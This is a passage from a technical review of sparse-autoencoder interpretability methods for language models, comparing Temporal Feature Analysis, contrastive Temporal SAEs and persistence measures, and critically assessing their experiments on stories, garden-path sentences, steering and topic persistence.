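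They conclude that later hidden states contain more concepts. But the measure compares different texts, so it doesn't count the concepts in any one state. If each text's hidden state at position 500 contained just one of 100 possible topics, the dimension would be about 100. The rise in dimension could therefore mean that texts become easier to tell apart as their topics become clear.

The researchers also compared each hidden state with the hidden states 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity depended on the position in the text as well as the distance between the tokens. The surrogate for this test replaces each similarity with the average for that distance, so its similarities hardly vary with position.

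Finally, they tested how much of a hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of the states before it. With 500 earlier tokens, such sums explained up to 80 per cent of the variance. This test is weaker than prediction because the weights are fitted to the current state. A sum of 500 vectors is also flexible, since even 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22 per cent of any vector on average.

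The comparison in *Priors in Time* includes random directions, but 500 hidden states from an unrelated document would be a stricter control, since all of a model's hidden states probably share some directions. Repeated words may also contribute, because the hidden state at the second "the" in a text can draw on the state at the first, whatever the text is about.

### Why the SAE objective treats tokens as independent

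An SAE's training loss contains an assumption about which feature activities are likely before one looks at the data. Let $z_t$ be the feature activities at token $t$, and let the columns of $D$ be the feature directions. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the activities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the activities given the hidden states is proportional to a likelihood times a prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. Minimising the loss therefore finds the most probable activities, if the reconstruction error stands for the likelihood and the penalty for the prior. Undoing the logarithm gives the prior:

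$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)\right) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(z_t)\right)$$

The joint probability has a separate factor for each token, so the tokens are independent under the prior. The factors also have the same form, so the prior assumes the same distribution at every position. This is Proposition 4.1 of the paper.

Suppose the activities add up to 3 at "plants" and to 2 at "convert". The prior is proportional to $e^{-3\lambda} \times e^{-2\lambda}$. The factor for "convert" doesn't depend on which features were active at "plants", so under this prior, a plant-biology feature is no more likely to be active at "convert" if it was active at "plants".

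The proof also covers TopK and BatchTopK. For BatchTopK, it replaces the budget for the whole batch with a common penalty on each token's departure from the average number of active features. Under the actual budget, extra features at one token leave fewer for the others, so the tokens aren't strictly independent, but this dependence is unrelated to what the tokens mean.

The number of active features should therefore follow the same distribution at token 5 as at token 500. If later hidden states contain more concepts, too few features will be active to represent them all.

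The prior doesn't force features to switch on and off from token to token, though. An SAE applies the same encoder at every token, so if two neighbouring hidden states both point strongly towards plant biology, a feature for that topic will be active at both. How consistent the features are still depends on the hidden states.

### Why similar hidden states can get different features

Proposition 4.2 is about hidden states that are close together in the model's space, and the states of neighbouring tokens often aren't. Suppose the states in some region can vary in $m$ independent directions, but the SAE uses only $K < m$ active features. While the same features stay active, the reconstruction can vary in at most $K$ directions, so the SAE has to switch features to follow the rest of the variation.

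If the states lie on a flat sheet, so that $m = 2$, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time, each reconstruction must lie on the line given by its active feature. Covering the sheet takes many lines, and two very similar states may fall on different lines and share no active feature.

The proposition in the main text includes $K = m$, but the proof covers only $K < m$. When $K = m$, switching may be unnecessary. For example, one feature is enough for states along a straight line. The argument is also exact only for perfect reconstruction. If the SAE is allowed some error, states that are close enough can use the same features, and the proposition doesn't establish how close they must be.

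The researchers connect this result with feature splitting. If hidden states in texts about plants vary in more ways than the budget allows, an SAE may divide them among several sets of features, even though the model represents them as one connected region. Showing that this happens would require measuring the dimension of that region, which is different from the dimension across unrelated texts.

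### Temporal Feature Analysis

The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), assumes independence only for the part of a hidden state that the context doesn't account for. The conference version of *Priors in Time* calls the method a Temporal SAE, but Bhalla and colleagues use that name for a different method, which trains features to agree across neighbouring tokens. TFA splits each hidden state in two:

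$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The code $z_{p,t}$ describes the predictable part and $z_{n,t}$ the new part. To find the predictable part, TFA encodes every hidden state as $u_t = \phi(D^\top x_t)$, where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. An attention layer then compares $u_t$ with the codes of earlier tokens and combines those codes. In simplified form, this is a weighted average:

$$z_{p,t} = \sum_{s<t} w_{t,s}\, u_s, \qquad \sum_{s<t} w_{t,s} = 1$$

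TFA also rescales the result to fit $x_t$ as closely as possible, which makes the remainder perpendicular to the predictable part. A TopK or BatchTopK step, written $\sigma$, then encodes the remainder:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\left(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\right)$$

Training minimises the error of the two parts together, with a sparsity constraint only on the new part:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

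In an invented example that omits the encoding step, each hidden state has two numbers, one for plant biology and one that is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. "Plants" is (4, 3), "convert" is (4, −3) and "sunlight" is (4, 3). If attention at "sunlight" weights the two earlier words equally, the predictable part is their average, (4, 0), which contains only the topic. Subtracting this from "sunlight" leaves (0, 3), which marks the current word as a noun.

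But attention at "sunlight" could also give all its weight to "plants", the earlier word most like it. The predictable part would then be (4, 3), and the remainder would be zero. This can happen because the current hidden state is the query, the input that determines how much weight each earlier word gets. The predictable part can therefore contain information about the current word, and a better name for it might be the part that TFA can rebuild from earlier states using the current one as the query.

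The researchers trained TFA and ordinary SAEs on a billion tokens from the Pile. On web text, TFA and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma's hidden states. Across stories, web text and code, the predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the size of TFA's reconstruction. By itself, however, it explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the new part explained 64 to 66 per cent.

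The implication depends on whether the variance is computed within a single text or across many. Within a single text, a constant topic signal would explain little of the variance, so low figures would be expected. Across many texts, differences in topic would add to the variance, and low figures would suggest that much of the predictable part is the same in all texts.

The division also depends on the layer and the training run. At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context the model doesn't need for the next token. If so, the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may suit those layers. In some runs, the new part suddenly took over and the predictable part contributed nothing. This happened often with Llama until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK.

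### Events in stories

The researchers first looked at short children's stories, including one in which a baby finds a case full of jewels in a shop and wraps it up for his parents. When they grouped tokens by the similarity of their BatchTopK features, the groups mostly reflected wording, so occurrences of "and" from different parts of the story were close together. When they grouped tokens by TFA's predictable part instead, they got stretches of neighbouring tokens that roughly matched the story's events.

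They also split the hidden states into slow and fast components, much as Tamkin and colleagues did with BERT. The table shows how similar each method's activity is to each component, where 1 means that the activity and the component arrange the tokens in the same way.

| Method | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE (the early version, with a penalty) | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
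| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TFA, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The ordinary SAEs resemble the fast component more, but they still contain the slow one. The cut-off was a tenth of the highest measurable frequency, or a cycle of about 20 tokens. "Slow" here can therefore mean a change from one sentence to the next, which is much faster than the document-level band in the BERT experiment.

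For a more systematic test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes in events, most of them under 150 tokens. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one of them opens a laptop and types a Python program. GPT-5 also marked the event boundaries, and the researchers checked them. They subtracted the average code to remove anything common to all tokens, then compared the codes of pairs of tokens.

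With TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the average similarity was 0.12 to 0.13 within an event and 0.01 to 0.02 across events. With the early type of SAE, it was about 0.3 within an event and 0.2 across events. The clearest separation was 0.56 within an event and −0.04 across events. A table in the conference version lists those two values under the new part, but according to the text, the predictable part was by far the most similar within events, so the table's labels are probably swapped.

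However, tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text. The predictable part is an average over earlier states, so it will be similar for tokens that follow similar stretches of text. If attention spreads its weight evenly over 20 earlier tokens, one more token can change the average only a little. A plain moving average of the hidden states, or of ordinary SAE features, might therefore show many of the same events. Comparing pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary, would also help to separate the effect of the event from that of distance.

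The story about the jewels shows how much smoothing TFA does. The researchers plotted the path from token to token on a simplified map and measured how much it winds, with lower values for straighter paths. The model's own hidden states scored 76.9 and the predictable part scored 2.8. The hidden states may contain a slow signal, but their path as a whole is not smooth, so the smoothness of the predictable part comes partly from the method.

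Another test counts against a purely mechanical explanation. When the researchers trained TFA with only its attention module, blocks of similar tokens still appeared, but they were less distinct and the path wound more. Attention over earlier tokens evidently doesn't guarantee the clearer division, which emerged only when a sparse code also captured the fast changes.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

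"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence. Most readers take "man" for a noun until they reach "the boat" and have to reread it as a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes separately for the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar the verb's code was to the other two.

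They reasoned that the model can't determine the role of "man" until it reaches "the boat", so it has to keep both readings available. A code that reflects this should give about the same similarity between verb and subject in both kinds of sentence, and a higher similarity between verb and object.

The predictable part fitted this description. In it, the similarity between verb and subject was 0.47 in one kind of sentence and 0.44 in the other, and the similarity between verb and object was 0.85 and 0.79. With BatchTopK features, the similarity between verb and subject was 0.05 in one kind and 0.44 in the other. In individual sentences, the predictable part also grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the BatchTopK features grouped them according to the misleading one.

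*Priors in Time* describes this as parsing the sentences correctly, which is too strong. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "man" is the same whether the text continues with "the boat" or "was asleep". TFA uses only that state and earlier ones, so its code at "man" can't reflect the correct reading if only the later words reveal it. We would expect stable similarities from a code that keeps both readings, but also from one that ignores the difference. Even a successful result would be about grammar within a sentence rather than the topic or genre of a passage.

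### Dialogue and an invented map

For dialogue, the researchers ran the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations between a user and an AI assistant through the version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions, although they had trained TFA and the SAEs on the original model. On a two-dimensional map of the tokens, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. It also arranged tokens smoothly from early to late. Ordinary SAE features formed diffuse clouds, and their path through a single conversation was much more winding, with winding scores of about 25 to 30 compared with 2 for the predictable part.

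Most of these excerpts contained only one turn, so the user's words usually came before the assistant's. Position alone would separate the speakers fairly well. Conversations with many short turns would be a better test, because each speaker's words would occur both early and late.

For the paper's only causal test, the researchers placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and generated a long string with no ordinary meaning by repeatedly stepping from one word to a neighbouring one. After enough of this text, a language model learns which words can follow each other, and its hidden states come to mirror the grid. The predictable part reproduced the grid clearly, but ordinary SAE features did so only partially.

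They then replaced the model's representation of its current place on the grid with the one for another word. If the replacement worked, the model should predict the neighbours of the new word. This happened for four of the nine words when they used the predictable part. It did not happen with any ordinary SAE. The main text says that it did not happen with any other code either, but according to an appendix, two of the four words also responded to a change in the new part.

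Compared with the maps and similarities, this result is better evidence that the predictable part contains contextual information the model uses. The grid exists only in the text, so the model must have derived it from context rather than learned it in training. Because the position on the grid changes with every word, the result also shows that contextual information in the predictable part need not change slowly or describe the whole passage.

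### Is the predictable part the meaning of the passage?

Topic should be in the predictable part, since it usually stays the same from one sentence to the next. The predictable part should also contain many other things, such as the position in the text, the speaker, the language, and any features of the current word that resemble earlier words. Some information about the passage is new, however. If an apparently sincere review ends with "and then I woke up", the last words change what the whole text is about, and TFA would probably put much of that change in the new part.

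As with features at full stops, a direct test would keep the word fixed and check whether a probe can identify the topic from the predictable part. Repeating the test with a version of TFA that doesn't use the current state as its query would show how much the result depends on that state. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to testing topic. It joins four exam sentences, on biology, physics, business ethics and government, into one sequence and compares the codes of every pair of tokens. The paper's own method, which learns how long each feature lasts, separated the four subjects more clearly than TFA's predictable part did. However, the comparison covers only that sequence and comes from researchers proposing a competing method.

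Even if the predictable part contains the topic, it is hard to find there. An ordinary SAE in that comparison had about 20 active features per token. TFA's combined code had about 2,660 nonzero entries per token on the small model Pythia-160M and 3,680 on Gemma 2 2B, and only 20 of these belonged to the new part. Nobody can describe a hidden state by reading thousands of labels, and an entry that is active on most tokens is hard to label.

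The researchers argue that the code for the predictable part is dense but simple. In an analysis of stories, web text and code, about 2,000 dictionary entries accounted for most of the predictable part, but they varied together. Their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they use, was about 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the new part.

A few dozen directions would be manageable, but each would be a mixture of many entries, and the paper doesn't label them. Its examples of readable features, for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, all come from the new part. So TFA produces labels for the new part, which resembles an ordinary SAE, and a smoother but unlabelled signal for the context. A low rank would also result if the predictable part stayed nearly constant through each event, whether or not it represented what the event is about.

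TFA's results therefore reflect both the language models and TFA's own design. Before training TFA, the researchers measured how much the models' hidden states depend on earlier text, so this dependence is a property of the models. The split into a predictable part and a new part comes from TFA's architecture, which requires one part to be built from earlier tokens and leaves the other to account for what remains. The loss does not specify that either part should represent topics.

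### Size and reconstruction

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also criticises TFA for its size. TFA's attention module works on the feature codes rather than the much shorter hidden states. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, it therefore needs four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, which add about 1.07 billion parameters. An ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of the same size has about 75 million parameters.

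The same researchers trained all methods on about 500 million tokens. The reconstruction column gives the share of variance explained, and the label column gives the automated interpretability score, which for TFA covers only the new part.

| Model | Method | Reconstruction | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK SAE | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | TFA | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.87 |
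| Gemma 2 2B | TFA | 0.62 | 0.78 |

TFA's reconstruction also depends on many small entries. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries at each token, TFA explained 29 per cent of the variance on Gemma, compared with 72 per cent for the BatchTopK SAE.

These results conflict with the equal scores in *Priors in Time*. Training time may be one reason, since the original experiments used twice as many tokens, and a module with a billion parameters may need more tokens than a simple SAE. The learning rates also differed, and TFA's training is known to be unstable. Still, TFA is harder to use if it needs more data and more careful tuning to match a simple SAE. The lower label scores are also a concern because only the new part has labels.

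The original paper partly anticipates the objection about size. It presents TFA as a first, lightly tuned example and reports that shrinking the dimensions inside the attention layer left reconstruction about the same. If this holds up, most of the billion parameters are unnecessary. The smaller version would still need to be tested on topics, and its predictable part would still need labels.

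## Training features to agree across neighbouring tokens

TFA adds an attention module to separate information that changes slowly across tokens from information that changes quickly. Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE encodes each hidden state separately, as an ordinary SAE does, and changes only the training loss. The new loss rewards one group of features for activating similarly at neighbouring tokens.

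Training features to agree across neighbouring tokens was meant to avoid features like the one for "The" at the start of sentences. In a public Matryoshka SAE, nearly 60 features have labels about the word "the". Many of these may also depend on the topic, but they are active on too few words for anyone to follow the topic through a passage.

### The assumed split between slow and fast

The method starts from a simple picture of how people produce text. Each new token depends on the earlier tokens, on high-level variables $h_t$ such as the subject and the speaker's intent, and on low-level variables $l_t$ such as the grammatical gender of the current word. Bhalla and colleagues assume that $h_t$ stays nearly the same throughout a text. They also assume that the hidden state is a sum of two parts:

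$$x_t = g_H(h_t) + g_L(l_t), \qquad \lVert x_t - g_H(h_t) \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon$$

The high-level part alone approximates the hidden state to within a distance $\epsilon$, and the low-level part supplies the rest. The idea that meaning changes slowly and grammar quickly has a precedent in a 2004 model by Griffiths and colleagues. In that model, a short-range grammar model determines when to draw a word from an LDA-style topic model.

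The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If $h_t$ were the same at two tokens, both hidden states would lie within $\epsilon$ of the same point, so they could be at most $2\epsilon$ apart. But hidden states change a lot from word to word, as their winding path through the story about the jewels showed. So either $\epsilon$ is large and the slow part only roughly approximates the hidden state, or the slow part has to change with the words too.

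### The contrastive loss

A Temporal SAE has about 16,000 features, and the first 20 per cent of them form the high-level group. It uses the reconstruction loss of a two-level Matryoshka SAE, which adds the error of the high-level features alone to the error of all the features together.

The new term applies only to the high-level features. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, shuffled so that different pairs mostly come from different texts. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activity at the second token of pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the activity at the first, and $s$ their cosine similarity. The contrastive term is

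$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} + \text{the same with the two tokens exchanged}$$

The numerator rewards similarity between a token and its real neighbour, and the denominator penalises the token's similarity to tokens in the other pairs.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, from texts on plant biology, tax law and football. If the high-level features agree perfectly within each pair and have nothing in common across pairs, each pair contributes $-\log(e/(e+2))$, or about 0.55, to the first half of the loss. If the features were identical at every token of every text, all similarities would be 1, even between unrelated tokens. Each pair would then contribute $\log 3$, or about 1.10, the same as if no two tokens had any feature in common. Without the denominator, these constant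 features would minimise this half of the loss despite containing no information about any text. The reconstruction loss also penalises them, because a constant can't rebuild varied hidden states.

The contrastive term rewards whatever neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack, which could be the topic, the language, the author's style or a recurring name. It doesn't take account of which texts share a topic, so if two of the three texts were about plant biology, it would still push their features apart. It compares only the directions of the two activity vectors, so all the high-level features could double in strength from one token to the next without any penalty.

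### Subjects, questions and parts of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 20 active features per token. They then encoded 20 tokens from each of a set of MMLU exam questions and trained probes to predict the subject of the exam, the question each token came from, and the token's part of speech.

With the same number of features, probes on the Temporal SAE were clearly better than those on Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at predicting the subject and the source question, and about as good at predicting part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia articles and a collection of web text.

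The result for source questions follows almost directly from the loss. A probe for the source question has to be trained on some of a question's tokens and tested on others, and the loss trains features to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different across texts. Predicting the subject is a better test because the loss doesn't train features to be similar in different texts on the same subject. But this test is fully convincing only if the probe is tested on questions it hasn't seen. If some of a question's tokens are in the training data and others are in the test data, the probe can get the subject right by recognising the question.

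Probing the two groups separately showed that the high-level features contain more information about subject and source question than the low-level ones, but part of speech was equally easy to predict from either group. The high-level features therefore also contain grammatical information, which is expected if they have to reconstruct every hidden state on their own.

### Smoothness and the usual benchmarks

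The smoothness columns in the table show each feature's largest relative jump, averaged across features, so lower values mean smoother features. The label score is the automated interpretability score.

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Label score | Smoothness, all | First 20% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
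| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.13 | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.13 | | |

The contrastive term barely worsens reconstruction, and the label scores are close. It also hardly makes the dictionary as a whole any smoother. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE and the BatchTopK SAE both score 0.13 for smoothness. But the term puts the smoother features in one group and the more abrupt ones in the other, so a researcher who wants to follow a passage knows which features to look at first.

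This measure has a serious weakness because it depends on the single largest jump. A plant-biology feature that switches on halfway through a text and stays on gets about the same score as a feature that fires on a single word, if their activity is equally strong.

An appendix reports measures that cover the whole sequence. One uses wavelets to divide the strength of fast changes by the strength of slow changes. The high-level group scored 3.85, compared with 7.94 for the first 20 per cent of the Matryoshka SAE, so the contrastive term made a clear difference. On a similar measure based on Fourier analysis, these two groups scored 0.75 and 0.77, while the remaining 80 per cent of the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.89. Nesting therefore separates slow features from fast ones to some extent even without the contrastive term.

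The contrastive term also didn't stop specific features from absorbing parts of general ones. On a standard test, the absorption rate was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a difference well within the variation in the results.

### Four texts joined together

To see how features behave when the subject changes, Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts: a biology question about a herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and an algebra question about abelian groups. They plotted the eight most active features of the Temporal SAE for Gemma. Different features switched on and off where the texts joined, and their activity was fairly steady within each text, although in the biology question it rose and fell with each answer option.

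The most active features of the other SAEs either fluctuated much more or stayed on through all four texts, so they were of little use for telling the texts apart.

Some of the Temporal SAE's features kept firing after the text they responded to had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains the earlier context and that the Temporal SAE detects it. The SAE's design supports this explanation because its encoder has no memory, so a feature that is active on the algebra question must be responding to something in the hidden states there.

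However, a feature may fire on a later text for reasons unrelated to the earlier one. One of the eight features is labelled "Formal language", which would suit both Darwin's letter and a question about abelian groups. Running the algebra question alone would show which explanation is right. If the feature is then inactive, its activity on the question in the joined text must have come from the earlier passages.

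If a feature's activity is left over from an earlier topic, it is a wrong indication of the current sentence's subject but a correct reading of what information the model has at that token. A smooth feature may therefore be a poor guide to where a topic ends.

### What people preferred in a set of responses

Bhalla and colleagues also used the features to study a dataset from Anthropic, in which people compared two responses from an AI assistant and chose the better one. They took 1,000 pairs from the part about harmful requests, averaged each feature's activity over each response, and looked for features that were more active in the rejected responses.

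Some of the top features had labels one would expect, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", turned out to be related to response length, though they seemed irrelevant at first. People often chose a short, unhelpful reply over a long one that complied with a harmful request, so rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. A Matryoshka SAE gave less useful results, including a feature for bicycle parts.

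The study shows that Temporal SAEs can help people explore a dataset, but it gives little evidence about whether single features stay active throughout a passage, because averaging over a response would also pick up a feature that fires only on the names of crimes. The listed features aren't consistently high-level, either. The top one is labelled "varied text concepts", and the eleventh is labelled "the word the".

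### Steering with 30 features

The steering experiment is better evidence about the model because it tests whether the features' directions affect what Gemma writes. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features one at a time, at nine levels from 10 to 15,000. They did the same with similar features from their own Matryoshka SAE and from the best public one. Llama 3.3 70B rated each output from 0 to 3 both for coherence and for how strongly it contained the concept in the feature's label.

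Steering with Temporal SAEs gave the best combinations of the two ratings. In one example, the model continued the words "We find" while steered at the highest strength shown. It produced a readable description of a 42-year-old smoker's chest X-ray with the Temporal SAE's feature for medical case reports, but a long string of repeated digits with the Matryoshka SAE's feature for medical research. The Temporal SAE also worked over a wider range of strengths. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because steering raises a feature at every token, which is closer to normal for a feature that is usually active throughout a passage.

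Part of the advantage may come from the choice of features. The paper defines the high-level group as the first features in the dictionary. If the published feature numbers follow that definition, at least seven of the Temporal SAE's features were outside the group, including those for vaccines, smells and metastasis, and at least 14 of the Matryoshka SAE's features were outside the corresponding group. Since later features in a nested dictionary tend to be more specific, the experiment partly compares general features with specific ones. Comparing features from the two groups of the same Temporal SAE would test the explanation more directly.

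The labels also affect the ratings, because it is easier to write something that fits a broad label. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this for the public SAE, whose labels are narrower. They compared their feature for "sports and leisure activities", for example, with one for "sports players" from their own Matryoshka SAE.

Even so, the medical case report example meets the standard for a change of content. The direction changed the subject of the text, which was still readable and varied in its wording. Gemma therefore evidently uses information along that direction, whether or not the feature is normally active throughout a medical report.

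### The distance between partner tokens

Bhalla and colleagues varied the training to see which choices mattered. The table shows how each change affected a Temporal SAE for Pythia-160M, measured by the accuracy of probes that used five of its features and the smoothness of its high-level group.

| Change in training | Subject | Source question | Part of speech | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
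| Partner token drawn at random from fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Half of all features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| A tenth of all features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Penalty on differences between neighbours instead of the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

Pairing each token with one from further back made it 11 percentage points easier to tell which question a token came from and 10 points harder to tell its part of speech. Neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase, so features can agree across them without reflecting anything larger than that phrase. To agree across 20 tokens, a feature has to represent something that lasts longer. The same model and text can therefore give features closer to the phrase or closer to the whole question, depending on how far apart the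 paired tokens are.

The features didn't get better at identifying the subject, though, which fits a loss that separates any two texts, even two on the same subject. The longer distance seems to add information about the particular text. The smoothness score stayed the same despite the large changes in the probes, further evidence that it is a poor measure of how much of a passage a feature represents.

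The last change replaces the contrastive term with a penalty on the squared difference in activity between neighbouring tokens, with no comparison to other texts. The high-level features became worse at identifying subjects and questions and, surprisingly, less smooth. The penalty may have been too weak relative to the reconstruction loss, since reconstruction improved slightly. If so, this isn't a clean test of how much the comparison with other texts contributes.

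The same trade-off appears in video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies similar losses to neighbouring patches and describes the weight of the contrastive term as controlling the balance between accurate reconstruction and features suited to a task. For text, Bhalla and colleagues suggest using separate groups of features for tokens, sentences, paragraphs and books. Each extra level would require more computation during training, and researchers would still have to choose the levels in advance.

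### Did training find the features or create them?

Training rewards the high-level features for being smooth, so their smoothness alone doesn't show that the model has passage-level features. But the encoder only gets one hidden state at a time, so a feature can stay active at "into" in the photosynthesis sentence only if the hidden state there contains something that distinguishes it from "into" in other passages. A Temporal SAE is therefore like a probe trained without labels. It can show that information is present at each token, but the loss may have combined many weak signals into a direction that the model never uses as a unit.

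Features in the high-level group also don't necessarily have anything to do with meaning. One of the steered features, numbered within the first 20 per cent, is labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share their first four letters but are not closely related in meaning.

Der and colleagues question the loss's assumption that conceptual features vary smoothly across neighbouring tokens, because in ordinary SAEs these features often fire at scattered positions. For example, the contrastive term would penalise a topic feature in the high-level group that fires only at full stops. The low-level group has no such constraint, so the feature could still appear there, but a researcher who looks only at high-level features would miss it.

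Der and colleagues make this observation in passing and don't say how common such features are. Training could also be the cause of the scattered firing, since it favours brief activity in ordinary SAEs just as it favours continuous activity in Temporal SAEs, so neither pattern reliably shows how the model represents a topic. Measuring how far the hidden state points in a feature's direction at each token is more informative than looking at the SAE's activity.

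*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* does this with newly trained Temporal SAEs for the same layers of the same two models, though its Pythia model was trained on deduplicated data. The researchers measure how long the hidden state keeps pointing in a feature's direction more than average after the feature fires. This signal should last longer for high-level features if they represent slower-changing information than low-level ones. The paper reports that persistence did not clearly separate the two groups. This is the strongest evidence against the preset division, because it concerns the model's hidden states rather than the activity that the loss shapes. However, the researchers propose a competing method, and the result depends on how well they reproduced the original training.

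The smoothness scores, where lower values mean smoother features, raise some doubt about that. For Gemma, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. For Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues report 0.09 and 0.17, but *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.18 and 0.11, making the high-level group less smooth. Both papers use the same formula, so the definition can't explain the reversal.

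The two Pythia values may be in the wrong columns, since swapping them would give 0.11 and 0.18, close to the original result. The same paper describes the high-level features as smooth by design, which fits its Gemma scores but not its Pythia scores. If the values are in the right columns, the contrastive term did not make the high-level features smoother in the new Pythia model, and the finding about persistence would be little evidence about the original model.

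The new version was also trained with different weights. The published formula weights the two reconstruction terms equally, but the new version gives the high-level group's reconstruction error a weight of 0.2 and the other term a weight of 0.8. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which compares Temporal SAEs with features learned from chunks of text, also uses 0.2 and 0.8. This change is unlikely to have caused the reversal, because a lower weight should leave the high-level features freer to be smooth.

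The re-test did find some grouping by subject. In the sequence of four exam sentences on different subjects, the high-level features were on average 0.14 more similar within a subject than across subjects, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka features showed almost no such difference. But on two-dimensional maps of tokens from five exam subjects, the high-level features only partly separated the subjects. For Gemma, they set European history apart and left the other four mixed together. Bhalla and colleagues had found strong clusters by subject in a similar map for Pythia.

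## Letting each feature learn how long it lasts

A Temporal SAE reserves a fifth of its features for slow information before training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a method in which every feature learns how long to stay active, and the only training goal is to reconstruct hidden states. The researchers first looked for slow information in ordinary SAEs, which have no built-in preference for it.

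### How long a signal lasts in ordinary SAEs

They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For a feature with direction $d$, they measured how far each hidden state points in that direction, $p_t = d \cdot x_t$. The feature's persistence at a distance of $\tau$ tokens is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}$$

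Suppose $p$ averages 1 over all text and 5 where the feature is active. If its average eight tokens later is 3, then $R(8) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$, so half the rise is left. A value of 0 means the signal has returned to its average over all text. The measure uses the hidden state itself, so it can detect a signal too weak to activate the feature in the SAE.

As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. Each sentence still makes sense, but no topic continues from one to the next.

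In real documents, the median persistence of BatchTopK features on Pythia was 0.62 after one token, 0.16 after 64 and 0.10 after 512. On Gemma it was 0.04 after 512 tokens. In the control, persistence fell to about zero at long distances. Power laws fitted to these curves imply that doubling the distance reduces persistence by about a fifth in real documents but by almost half in the control.

The signal therefore lasts longer when a text stays on one subject, but repeated words could explain part of this. Suppose a feature detects only the word "plants", so its $p$ is 5 on that word and 1 on every other. In an article where one word in 20 is "plants", $p$ averages 1.2 even 500 tokens after the feature fires, which gives a persistence of 0.05. This is about Gemma's value at the longest distance, even though the feature retains nothing from earlier words. Repetition is less likely to explain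 Pythia's 0.16 after 64 tokens, since few words are that common. The control doesn't separate the two explanations, because mixing documents removes both the topic and the repeated words.

Changing the earlier text while keeping the later words the same would separate them. Chien and colleagues did this with their word-level LSTM. They took long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, replaced everything before a ", and" with a random passage from elsewhere in the novel, and measured how quickly each unit returned to the value it had with the original beginning. The difference halved in under three words for about 70 per cent of the units, and took more than seven words to halve for about 13 per cent. When the earlier part ended in a full stop instead, it had little effect on most units. However, these are units of a recurrent network, and nobody has reported the same test for SAE features in a transformer.

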